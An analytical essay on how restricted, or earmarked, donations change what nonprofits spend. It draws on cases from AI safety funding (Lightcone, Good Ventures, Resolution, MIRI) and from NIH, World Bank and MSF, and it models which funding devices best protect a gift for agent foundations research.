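The 2023 decision seems to have hurt Lightcone's work on software for grantmakers most. Habryka later wrote that he had stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a program to help more funders give to important causes, in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything except LessWrong. He conceded that Open Philanthropy might reasonably have thought that Jaan Tallinn, the founder of SFF, was better placed to pay. The work eventually resumed when the software became the basis of Lightcone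 Commons.

It's much less clear that LessWrong gained anything. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million during this period, but perhaps mainly because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been another major supporter, collapsed. Lightcone returned about half of what that fund had given it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. With so much less money, it would probably have protected LessWrong whatever Open Philanthropy said. Open Philanthropy's steering may therefore have had little effect on the forum, even though losing support for other work had real consequences. To measure that effect, we'd need to know what Lightcone would have done with $2.96 million and no instructions.

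Tallinn, another of Lightcone's funders, took back money through an explicit formula. He and an associated charity helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate and treated this partly as an advance on future donations. Lightcone said in late 2024 that Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF's recommenders awarded Lightcone until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million. Until then, a recommender who awards Lightcone $1 million adds $500,000 to its budget. This is an unusual case in which someone can calculate part of the displacement before giving.

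### Refusing the whole organization

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, went beyond choosing among an organization's projects and announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. It explained that it had spread its leaders' attention too thinly and wanted to support fewer things, and that the decision wasn't a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

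According to Lightcone, Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend Good Ventures money for groups working in certain areas, including community building among rationalists, the movement that grew up around LessWrong. The restriction applied to groups that did almost any of this work, even if it was only a fraction of what they did, so Lightcone couldn't avoid it by promising to spend the money on something else.

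That rule makes sense for a funder who expects recipients to offset earmarks. Even if a gift had been restricted to technical AI research, Lightcone could have moved its own money into rationalist events. If a funder wants to avoid enlarging a particular activity and the recipient has flexible money, giving the organization nothing is more reliable than earmarking a gift.

Moskovitz publicly gave a different reason for the decision. He argued that outsiders hold a funder responsible for what its grantees do, however many intermediaries stand between them. People in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but saying so publicly helped only a little. Even an earmark that works perfectly inside an organization doesn't stop this kind of association.

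Lightcone continued the work that had led to its loss of funding. In late 2025 it still described itself as a leader of the rationality community and ran conferences for that community. It had replaced some of the lost money with gifts from individuals, including $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb in 2023. Its next public fundraiser raised more than $2.1 million, enough to keep it open but less than the $3 million it wanted. The refusal left Lightcone poorer and more dependent on small donors, but doesn't seem to have changed its aims.

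Open Philanthropy's staff don't know how much funding Lightcone lost because of Good Ventures' decision. A grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. But because of that decision, Open Philanthropy never determined whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and the grantmaker wasn't sure what it would have chosen.

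Rethink Priorities also lost funding when Good Ventures exited. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...*, much of its research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals had depended on that money. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding and needed more donations to continue. Like private colleges after the 2008 crash, Rethink Priorities apparently hadn't replaced all the lost money from its unrestricted funds. It may have had too little to spare, so this doesn't show that it would keep spending its own money on a project after receiving a new donation earmarked for that project.

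Work on digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, seems to have lost money too. Rethink Priorities raised some replacement funding for it but no long-term commitments. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider this area again. A donor who stepped in after Good Ventures left in 2024 might have had little chance of replacing money it would otherwise have given that year, but a much larger chance two years later.

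### A new organization for one agenda

Coefficient Giving has also directed money by helping to launch an organization that does only the work the funder wants to support. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, and plans to use AI systems to speed up the theory. It aims to find methods that justify more confidence in powerful AI, or evidence that alignment is hard.

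Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base of the grant. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and will initially be Resolution's only funder.

Funding Resolution directs money to its research agenda more reliably than an ordinary earmark could, because Resolution began with no other donors' money and no unrelated program to move it to. Nearly every dollar should go to the agenda, except for a small regranting budget within the base, which Resolution plans to spend on alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure the field shares. Resolution can still shift money between theory and experiments, so a donor who wanted to fund only theory could not be sure that the gift would increase spending on it.

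The condition affects how large Resolution can get. Coefficient Giving can hold back up to a third of the money if Resolution can't hire enough good people. If Resolution had received all $160 million upfront, it might have been tempted to lower its hiring standards. The announcement gives no hiring targets, so it's hard to judge how demanding the condition is.

Resolution hopes to attract other funders later. If one of them paid for $10 million of computing, Resolution might need less from Coefficient Giving, which under the computing condition could then release less of the $52 million. The new donor's gift would then free money at Coefficient Giving as well as pay for Resolution's computing.

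Full pass-through in dollars also doesn't guarantee a proportional rise in alignment research. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic salaries, though it can't match the equity that frontier labs offer. Suppose it hires 20 researchers, 15 of whom already worked on alignment at universities or small nonprofits. The field gains five researchers at first, plus whatever more the other 15 achieve with better colleagues and more computing power. Their old employers might also hire replacements. Resolution is too new for anyone to know how much of its work would have happened elsewhere.

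### Influence before the grant

Coefficient Giving influences established organizations too, sometimes before they have asked for anything. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it describes encouraging grantees to think about how they could spend more, including on computing and higher salaries. It gives two examples of grantees that it encouraged to bring bigger plans:

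- Redwood Research, the AI control group, where Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, where they recommended $68 million over three years. This is more than twice what Coefficient Giving had given it in the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programs on the economics of AI.

This kind of influence is very hard to measure. Suppose a grantmaker suggests an economics program, Epoch includes one in its proposal, and the grantmaker approves it. The grantmaker doesn't need an earmark, because Epoch already plans to run the program. If asked how it would spend an unrestricted dollar, Epoch might truthfully say economics. An earmark for the program would then appear to have no steering effect, even if the grantmaker had changed Epoch's mind. But Epoch may also have wanted an economics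 program for years and lacked the money, in which case the suggestion changed only the size of its request.

### When the organization changes course

A donor who gives without restrictions accepts that the organization may change what it works on. From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe (MIRI 2025). Its agent foundations team produced some of the best-known work on that agenda. MIRI has since turned to warning about the race to build superintelligence, and its recent output includes policy research and a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

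A donor who gave MIRI $10,000 in 2019 because they liked agent foundations may therefore have helped to publicize a book, if MIRI saved the money. MIRI broke no promise, since both kinds of work serve its mission. If the donor had restricted the gift to agent foundations, MIRI would have had to spend it there or ask the donor to lift the restriction. A restriction could have mattered a great deal if the money was still in the bank when the strategy changed, but hardly at all if MIRI would have spent it on agent foundations in 2019 anyway.

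Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI is also about a change of course, but by the whole organization. Musk gave OpenAI roughly $40 million when it was a new nonprofit, judging by Pirate Wires' comparison with the Resolution grant. He later sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded, which OpenAI denied. His complaint was about what OpenAI had become, not about money moving between research teams, so even a complete record of how it spent the $40 million wouldn't settle what his gifts had obliged it to remain.

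The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it after deciding to step back from the work. In *Closing the LTFF*, they explain that they believed donors had trusted them to make sure the money served its intended purposes. EA Funds, which hosted the fund, has started a Transformative AI Fund that covers much of the same ground.

When gifts to the ARM Fund freed money in the Long-Term Future Fund, some of it could go to biosecurity. Such gifts are now more likely to free money in the Transformative AI Fund, which supports early-stage projects to reduce risks from powerful AI. A donor to the ARM Fund may still displace another fund's grant, but the freed money is more likely to stay in AI safety.

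## Can earmarked money take an organization outside its specialty?

An interpretability group might do no work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. If it accepts $800,000 earmarked for governance, it can't offset the gift by moving other governance money elsewhere, because it has none. Every dollar of the gift therefore adds to its governance spending, so pass-through is 1. The steering effect is also 1, because the group would have put none of an unrestricted gift into governance.

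But the group probably spends nothing on governance because nobody there knows much about it. So an earmark is most certain to change a group's budget in the areas where it is likely to achieve the least with the money.

The donor could also give the $800,000 to a specialist governance institute, which would spend even an unrestricted gift on governance. Leaving other funders aside, governance spending rises by $800,000 whether the money goes to the institute or the group. If the group's governance work is half as useful per dollar as the institute's, choosing the group halves the value of the gift. To be the better choice, the group would have to offer something the institute lacks, such as people who can tell a regulator whether a company understands what happens inside its model.

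Even this earmark can end up funding other work. The group may have already planned to start a governance program next year, in which case the gift frees the money it would have spent on that program. The group could also count its existing work as governance. A researcher who already studies how to detect deception in models could add a policy section to the next paper and be paid from the governance budget. The Vietnamese communes did something similar when they used money for repairing roads to build new ones. The temptation to do this is probably greatest when the new work is far from what the staff like doing.

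### The price of a new direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move American medical researchers to a new topic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, runs open competitions in which scientists can propose almost anything that fits the agency's broad mission. It also issues "requests for applications," which set money aside for topics the agency has chosen, such as new technologies for studying the microbes that live in the human body. These requests are a kind of earmark that scientists can ignore.

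The study's logic comes from the economics of markets that are expensive to enter. If scientists lost nothing by changing topics, they would respond to any request that offered more money than the open competitions, until the added competition brought the expected payoff back down. Any remaining gap in expected payoff shows roughly what scientists think they lose by switching. Some of that loss comes from laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialized knowledge that no longer helps and from scientists' preference for some questions over others.

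Myers measured the distance between a scientist and a request by comparing the text of the request with the scientist's earlier publications. Two texts get a high score when they share many topics, especially rare ones. The analysis covered 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request, and the scientist applied in about 5 of every 10,000 pairs.

Myers then estimated how that chance changed with similarity, the money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. No data show how many rivals a scientist expected. The number of actual applicants is a poor substitute, because a request that is attractive for reasons the data don't capture draws more applicants, which makes competition seem less of a deterrent than it is. So Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from their fit with the request and added up the predictions for everyone else.

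Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers also reran the model with different measures of similarity, putting similarity and money on a common scale. A one-standard-deviation rise in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as the same rise in money. The effect of similarity was also concentrated among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

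One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against the monkey version of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. On these estimates, the virologist would need about four times the funding to choose that project over the dengue vaccine.

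AI governance is much further from interpretability than that. But multiplying the $1 million by some number of standard deviations wouldn't give a sound estimate, because nobody has measured the distance and interpretability researchers don't have to replace a monkey laboratory. The NIH topics were also unusual. Agency staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps where they had no active grants. Scientists may have disliked some of those topics for reasons other than unfamiliarity, in which case part of the extra money compensated them for that. Pressure from Congress may have the opposite effect, since it tends to favor diseases with promising science.

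The new direction doesn't always last. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary of Myers's earlier draft, reports that the targeted grants raised publications by 16 to 24 percent but that many winners went back to their old interests when the money ended. The journals they published in were no more prestigious than before. Still, Myers found in the draft that targeted and open research had similar costs and benefits. Myers is slightly more favorable in the published version, suggesting that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

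Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. This "pivot penalty" held across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but thought that the study had underexplored the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changing tastes among journals might explain part of the result. For example, an outsider's paper could take longer to find readers.

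These studies are of individual scientists. An organization, unlike a scientist, can hire someone who already knows the new field, which avoids most of the pivot penalty for the new hire's own work. But the director still has to choose between candidates in a field they don't know and then judge whether the work is good.

### Strings on World Bank projects

An earmark can also raise the cost of work even in a field the organization knows well. The best evidence comes from development banks, where governments can either contribute to a common pool, called core funding, or pay for purposes they specify. Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of these banks' resources in 2020.

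*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares earmarked and core-funded projects in a sample of 7,571, of which 6,246 belong to the World Bank and the rest to four smaller organizations. It counts a project as earmarked if any of its money came with an earmark, and adjusts for country, sector and year of approval.

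The World Bank's own evaluators rate how well its staff did their job on each project, from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). Earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower, a small difference, though the researchers say it is typical of studies that use these ratings. But among roughly 3,000 projects with cost data, the earmarked ones cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise each year.

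Heinzel and colleagues blame administration. Staff have to raise the earmarked money, look after the donor and write extra reports, which leaves less time for problems in the field. Donors' conditions also make it harder to adapt a project when circumstances change. Projects that outsiders financed alongside the Bank support this explanation. They need less paperwork than projects financed through a trust fund, and their performance didn't fall, though costs still rose.

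Another possibility is that donors earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that donors prefer some types of loan to others. A project whose loan type is popular with donors is more likely to have an earmark, whatever its own merits. With this method, the gap in performance grew to 0.47 points, about seven times the simple estimate.

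The same method is less convincing on costs. It implies that an earmark makes supervision about 20 times as expensive, which is hard to believe, and the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Perhaps the loan types differ in some way the researchers couldn't control for. The simple estimates are safer to use.

The results from the other four organizations are mixed. Earmarked projects scored significantly lower at the African Development Bank, by 0.39 points. The differences were too imprecise to interpret at the Asian bank, the Caribbean bank (which had only 14 projects in the sample), and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, where earmarked projects scored slightly higher. More importantly, the World Bank result didn't hold when the researchers looked at whether projects achieved their objectives. Earmarks seem to have made projects more expensive to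 run and slightly less well managed, but it's unclear whether the people the projects served benefited any less.

All this concerns work that the banks do routinely, such as schools, clinics and water systems. A group that takes earmarked money for an unfamiliar subject may have to learn the subject as well as meet the donor's conditions. But a donor who wants one short report a year imposes a much lighter burden than a government that must satisfy its own parliament and auditors.

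### Who ends up setting the agenda

A donor who pays for one project may come to influence the rest of the organization. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built *resource dependence theory* around the idea that organizations respond to whoever controls what they need. A funder has more influence when the organization can't do without the money, when the funder is free to withdraw it, and when few other funders could replace it.

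An $800,000 grant over two years is $400,000 a year. That would be 9 percent of the new budget for a group that already has $4 million a year, and the group could lose it without much trouble. It would be 29 percent for a group with $1 million, and the director would hesitate to displease the donor. But Pfeffer and Salancik didn't expect organizations simply to obey. Organizations that notice their dependence look for other funders, as Lightcone did after Good Ventures stopped supporting it.

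Nonprofit managers worry about *mission drift*, in which an organization gradually moves away from its purpose as it pursues funding. This can happen without any pressure from the donor. For example, two people hired with a governance grant may attend strategy meetings, argue sincerely for more governance work and write the next grant application. After five years, half of the organization's work may be policy, though nobody decided that it should be.

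The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes a possible case in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In the 1920s, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, then offered it money for a legal campaign that came to concentrate on education. Francis argues that the fund used its financial leverage to move the NAACP away from racial violence, and calls this "movement capture."

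It is a strong example because the NAACP's leaders knew their own field far better than the donor did. But the NAACP kept lobbying for a federal antilynching law through the 1930s, and its education cases led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated public schools. Someone who thinks the NAACP should have kept its focus on violence can call this drift, while others can call it one of the best grants ever made. We don't know what the NAACP would have done without the offer.

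Broader data support the theory less. In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz studied religious congregations across the United States and nonprofits in Minneapolis–St. Paul. Government money didn't reduce political activity in either group, and may have increased it. If dependence routinely bent organizations toward their funders' wishes, one would expect at least some reduction.

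Political activity is only one part of a mission, so this doesn't rule out drift in what organizations work on. Drift is hard to test for, because a group that accepts governance money was probably already becoming interested in governance. It seems to be a real risk for a small group with one dominant funder, but the evidence doesn't show that restricted grants normally cause it.

### Costs the grant leaves out

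The more predictable problem is that the grant doesn't cover all the expenses it creates. Funders in the starvation cycle often pay less than the real overhead rate, and a new subject tends to widen the gap. An interpretability group that hires another interpretability researcher already has the right computers and contacts, and somebody who can review the work. To work on governance, it may need a lawyer, subscriptions to legal databases and regular trips to Washington.

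The organization may also need advice about lobbying. US charities can lobby only within limits, and a private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying. Explaining to legislators how interpretability works usually doesn't count as lobbying, but urging them to vote for a particular bill usually does. A group that has never dealt with this distinction will have to train its staff to recognize it.

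Hiring is harder when the money is temporary. A good policy researcher with a permanent job may not leave it for a two-year contract at a group that has never published on policy. The group can offer a permanent position, but then it has promised a salary it has no money for after the second year. If it offers only the contract, it may get a weaker candidate, or lose a good one who starts looking for another job six months before the contract ends.

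The loss of management attention is the effect least likely to show up in a budget. Suppose a director has ten hours a week to think about research, and the governance project takes three of them. The interpretability program's budget stays the same, but the program loses nearly a third of the director's help. In the model, this is another case of a negative *k*.

Some duties remain after the last payment. If the group builds a public database of AI laws, people will expect it to stay correct, and an outdated database under the group's name is worse than none. The group may have promised regulators a follow-up report, or told a university partner that it would supervise a student for three years. It also has to keep records in case the donor or an auditor asks how it spent the money.

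### When the new line lasts

Nearly every successful program began as unfamiliar work that looked like a bad idea. A director who accepted money only for what the group already did well would never find out what else it could do.

Researchers who enter a new field for a grant can stay in it after the grant ends, as Linus Pauling did. In the early 1930s, Pauling was a chemist at Caltech who worked out the structures of minerals and simple molecules. The Rockefeller Foundation wanted physical scientists to work on biology, and its natural sciences director, Warren Weaver, let Pauling know this. Pauling began to study hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. He kept working on biological molecules long afterwards, helped discover one of the basic shapes that proteins fold into, and showed with colleagues in 1949 that sickle cell anemia comes from abnormal hemoglobin.

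Pauling was hardly a typical grantee, and a single success is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed. But the details are useful. He brought techniques from chemistry that few biologists had, so he wasn't competing with them at what they did best. Years of support also gave him time to become good at the new subject.

Institutions can also keep a new line of work, as the University of Pennsylvania planned to do with its Mellon fellowships. An interpretability group is most likely to keep a governance program if it finds a use for its existing skills while working on the first grant. For example, it might learn that regulators badly want somebody to check the safety evidence companies submit, and that other funders will pay for this.

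That suggests a partial answer to the original paradox. There is usually some work that an organization could do well but has never been able to afford. It has little or no existing funding there to move elsewhere, so an earmark for that work would change what the organization does without taking it far from its specialty. For our group, studying what an auditor could learn from interpretability tools would qualify, but drafting a treaty would not.

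### How Médecins Sans Frontières gave back the choice

An organization that receives more earmarked money than it can use well can ask the donors to lift the earmark. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) did this after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004. Within about ten days, MSF announced that it had enough money for its tsunami work and asked people to give to its general emergency fund instead.

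MSF's specialty is emergency medicine. The tsunami killed a huge number of people but left fewer wounded survivors than an earthquake of similar size might have, and the affected countries soon needed houses, fishing boats and roads more than surgeons. MSF already had the money and could have become a construction charity for a few years, and no donor would have complained that it was helping tsunami victims.

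Instead, MSF asked people who had already given for the tsunami if it could spend their gifts on other emergencies. MSF said donors had earmarked about €110 million for the tsunami over the year. Nearly everyone it asked agreed, and around 1 percent wanted a refund. The released money helped pay for work in places including Niger, which had a severe hunger crisis in 2005, and Darfur in western Sudan.

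Some other aid groups were angry with MSF, because they were still raising money for the tsunami and feared donors would stop giving to everyone. MSF may also have had an unusually easy case, because it was famous and trusted and its donors mostly wanted to help somebody in an emergency. A donor who chose governance because they think interpretability is a dead end would be much less likely to agree to lift the restriction on their gift. Yet MSF's approach compares well with the American Red Cross's handling of the Liberty Fund, because MSF asked its donors first.

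### An offer of $800,000

Suppose the interpretability group has 15 employees and spends $4 million a year. A donor offers $800,000 over two years for a project on AI governance. The group would hire two policy researchers at $160,000 each per year, including benefits, for a total of $640,000 over the two years. Another $80,000 would pay for travel, workshops and legal advice, and the donor allows $80,000 for overhead. On paper, the grant covers the full cost of the project.

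The group then lists what the offer leaves out. All the figures are assumptions, and a real group should use its own.

| Cost over two years | How the group estimates it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered overhead | 25% of the $720,000 in direct costs, minus the $80,000 allowed | $100,000 |
| Recruitment | Advertising, a search firm and paid trial tasks | $40,000 |
| Extra administration | $40,000 for a normal project this size, multiplied by the World Bank's 1.5 | $20,000 |
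| Closing the program | Three months' pay for both researchers after the grant ends | $80,000 |
| Director's time | 10% of a person who costs $250,000 a year | $50,000 |
| Senior interpretability researcher's time | 20% of a person who costs $250,000 a year | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$390,000** |

The first four rows total $240,000, which the group would have to take from its flexible pool. The other $150,000 is time it already pays for and would otherwise spend on interpretability. If the cash would also have gone to interpretability, that program loses $390,000 of work out of $8 million, or about 5 percent.

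The earmark looks very good to the donor because, counting only cash, governance spending rises by $1.04 million, a pass-through of 1.3. The extra 30 cents per dollar comes from a group that may not have realized it was contributing.

The group could still be right to accept the grant. If the only alternative is that the donor keeps the money, the grant is worth taking when the $720,000 of direct governance work does at least 54 percent as much good per dollar as the interpretability work the group gives up. A group that thinks governance is important and has a good candidate in mind might easily meet that threshold. The overhead row may also be too high, since rent doesn't go up when two people use desks that were already empty.

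But the donor may be able to fund another organization instead. If a governance institute would do the same project equally well with the same $800,000, accepting the money adds nothing to governance work and costs interpretability work $390,000. The group should ask the donor who else could do the project and what happens to the money if the group says no. Donors don't always know, but sometimes they came to the group only because they had heard of it.

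The group then has four possible answers:

- It can accept if the project uses something it is unusually good at, if someone on the staff or board can judge the results, and if it can afford the $390,000. It should also be content to see the program end after two years. If it would be desperate to keep the two researchers, it should plan now for the $320,000 a year that they will cost.
- It can renegotiate if the idea is good but the terms are not. Paying for everything in the table would take $1.19 million. If the donor has only $800,000, the group could offer a project about two-thirds the size, or one closer to interpretability that needs less of the director's time. It could also ask for a third year, or for written permission to move the money if it can't find a good hire by a certain date.
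- It can pass the project on if a specialist would do it better. The simplest way is an introduction, after which the donor pays the specialist directly. The group could still lend its senior researcher for a few hours a week, at the donor's expense, which gives the project the one thing the specialist lacked. Taking the money and regranting it is usually worse, because the group remains responsible for a restricted gift that somebody else is spending.
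- It should refuse if nobody there could tell good governance work from bad, if the grant would make it dependent on a donor whose judgment it doubts, or if the donor expects the group to endorse policies it hasn't studied.

Timing matters for all four because the group can change the project with an email until it accepts the money. After that, the restriction binds the group, and two people have probably left their jobs to join.

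## How a donor can fund one alignment agenda

A donor who wants to expand one team at a larger organization can ask what the organization would spend on that team next year without the gift, with the gift earmarked for the team, and with the same gift unrestricted. Suppose the donor offers $500,000 for agent foundations and the answers are $1.2 million, $1.5 million and $1.3 million, respectively. The earmarked gift would raise the team's budget by $300,000, a pass-through of 0.6. The earmark itself would account for $200,000 of that increase, a steering effect of +0.4.

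Some nonprofits already publish part of this. Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, wrote in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it could pay for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026 and wanted $3.9 million to expand. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a letter from Mowshowitz's own small nonprofit, Balsa Research, which campaigns against a US shipping law. Balsa could run mostly as it does now and add a part-time editor with $250,000, or grow as fast as it thinks realistic with $650,000, hiring analysts at about $150,000 each. These figures cover whole organizations, so a donor who favors one team has to ask for that team's numbers.

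An organization that wants the gift has a reason to understate the team's budget without it. It's better to ask before naming an amount, and to compare the answer with what the team spent in the last two years. A few other questions help:

- How much of the team's current budget is flexible? If none of it is, the organization has nothing to withdraw this year.
- What happened to the team's headcount and flexible money after its last earmarked gift? One episode is thin evidence about *k*, the organization's willingness to offset, but it's better than a general assurance.
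- What would the team do with more money? A named candidate who is ready to start is a much better answer than "grow." If the team can't find anyone, it may be as full as Smile Train's surgery program.
- Who else would pay? The donor can ask which grant applications the team has pending, and look it up in Manifund's *Trace*, a database that gathers AI safety grants from public sources. Past grants don't reveal what a funder plans to do next, so an email to the likeliest funder may be more useful.

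### What each device prevents and costs

An ordinary earmark is easy to arrange. The alternatives prevent more, but they cost more time, money or control.

| Device | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Earmark | Spending the gift itself on other work | The organization can still move its own money |
| Earmark with a promised budget increase | A visible cut to the team's flexible money this year | Negotiation, and uncertainty about later budgets |
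| Conditional grant | Paying for growth that doesn't happen | Monitoring, and a temptation to hire badly to get the money |
| Gift that creates a new team | Offset at the start, since the organization spends nothing there yet | Often millions of dollars, and a team that may depend on one donor |
| Specialist organization | Moving money to another agenda | Its team may be weaker, and other funders may withdraw |
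| Direct funding of a researcher | Offset by an employer, if the researcher is independent | No colleagues or management, and usually no US tax deduction |
| Regranting fund | Mistakes the donor would make from not knowing the field | Fees, and someone else's priorities |
| Open call for proposals | Overlooking people the donor has never heard of | A lot of reading, and winners who may offset the grant anyway |

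A conditional grant works best when the organization can't meet the condition by rearranging its accounts. For example, if an organization has six agent foundations researchers, the donor could pay in quarterly installments as long as it employs eight. Counting people is easier than tracing flexible money, though the organization could still give an interpretability researcher a new job title. Coefficient Giving similarly made part of its grant to Resolution conditional on hiring success.

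Several groups specialize in agent foundations. Mowshowitz's 2025 list of nonprofits includes Orthogonal and CORAL, and he thought each could plausibly use between $250,000 and $2 million. His sources had become less enthusiastic about Orthogonal. CORAL is the laboratory of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, whose agenda MIRI used to fund. AFFINE, where Johannes Mayer wanted to hire help, could probably meet its needs with less than $250,000, so a $500,000 gift might be too large. These estimates are a year old, and in December 2026 Mowshowitz said he hadn't had time to update the list.

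The same list includes Eisenstat Research, two people who work at MIRI. If MIRI pays any of the group's costs, a gift to the group could free that money for MIRI's other work, so a donor has reason to ask the questions about offset even if the group seems like a specialist one.

Paying an individual can create the same problem, because a lab that already pays the researcher a salary may stop. An independent researcher has no such employer. Mowshowitz argues that unconditional grants to people the donor trusts are especially valuable because constant fundraising distorts research. He has a personal reason to think so, since anonymous donors fund his own writing this way. The donor has to know the person's work well, because nobody else will supervise it.

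A regranting fund suits donors who can't judge the work themselves. Jaan Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly so that he could honestly tell people he didn't make his own donation decisions, and wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was fundraising. However, the fund may not favor agent foundations as much as the donor does. Lightcone Commons is more flexible than an ordinary fund because donors can see all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit money. They can then choose projects themselves or follow an evaluator. Fees total 5 percent of the grants.

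Open calls work better on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It asked for full applications from 101 and announced 60 grantees. With about £27 million available, the average grant was around £450,000, so a donor with $500,000 would be running a competition for roughly one grant of that size. Open calls also take up applicants' time. Astralis Foundation estimates that its initial application takes under an hour, but 800 people spending an hour each would take 20 working weeks in total. And if few researchers work on agent foundations, an open call can't cheaply recruit more, because scientists want a lot of extra money to change topics.

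### A $500,000 gift for agent foundations

Suppose the donor is looking at an institute with several programs. The institute will spend $6 million next year without the gift, including $1.2 million on six agent foundations researchers. The other assumptions are:

- Of the $1.2 million, $900,000 is flexible. The institute would put 20 percent of any unrestricted gift into agent foundations, the same share as now.
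- *k* is 0.5, so the institute undoes half of what an earmark would change. The earlier calculations gave 0.25 for universities and 0.55 for state lotteries.
- A promised budget increase lowers *k* to 0.1. Negotiating it costs $20,000, including the institute's time, which the donor reimburses.
- A conditional grant prevents offset completely but costs $25,000 to write and monitor. There is a 20 percent chance that the institute can't make the hires, and then the donor gives the money to a specialist.
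- The donor values a dollar of the institute's other work at 20 cents, compared with a dollar of its agent foundations work.
- Agent foundations work elsewhere is worth 80 cents per dollar. Vetting a specialist or an independent researcher costs $10,000, and running an open call costs $60,000.
- A regranting fund charges $25,000, puts 60 percent of the rest into agent foundations and spends the remainder on projects the donor values at 20 cents per dollar.
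- All costs come out of the $500,000, and no other funder reacts.

With an ordinary earmark, the institute moves $200,000 (0.5 × 0.8 × $500,000) out of agent foundations, so that team gains $300,000, enough for one and a half researchers. The $200,000 pays for other work that the donor values at $40,000, which makes the whole gift worth $340,000 to the donor. The table gives this total for each device, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

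| Device | Base case | *k* is 0.1 | *k* is 1 | Outside work is as good as the institute's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Earmark | $340,000 | $468,000 | $180,000 | $340,000 |
| Earmark with promised increase | $449,000 | $449,000 | $449,000 | $449,000 |
| Conditional grant | $456,000 | $456,000 | $456,000 | $475,000 |
| Specialist or independent researcher | $392,000 | $392,000 | $392,000 | $490,000 |
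| Regranting fund | $266,000 | $266,000 | $266,000 | $323,000 |
| Open call | $352,000 | $352,000 | $352,000 | $440,000 |

The table leaves out a new team because $500,000 would not pay for one for long. That amount is also too small to exhaust the institute's flexible money, which would take more than $1.1 million even with *k* at 1.

In the base case, the conditional grant ranks first, but the inputs are too rough for its $7,000 lead over the promise to mean anything. The ranking depends mainly on *k* and on the quality of outside work. If *k* is below about 0.14, the donor should earmark the gift, because the offset is too small to justify paying for protection. If outside work is at least 96 percent as good as the institute's, funding the specialist is the best option. A donor with little time for research should therefore spend it comparing the institute's researchers with the specialist's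 and asking what happened after the institute's last earmarked gift.

The donor's opinion of the institute's other work matters too. If the donor values that work at 80 cents per dollar instead of 20, an unrestricted gift is worth $420,000, more than a gift to the specialist. An ordinary earmark is worth $460,000 and a promised increase $472,000, so the donor has much less to gain from bargaining.

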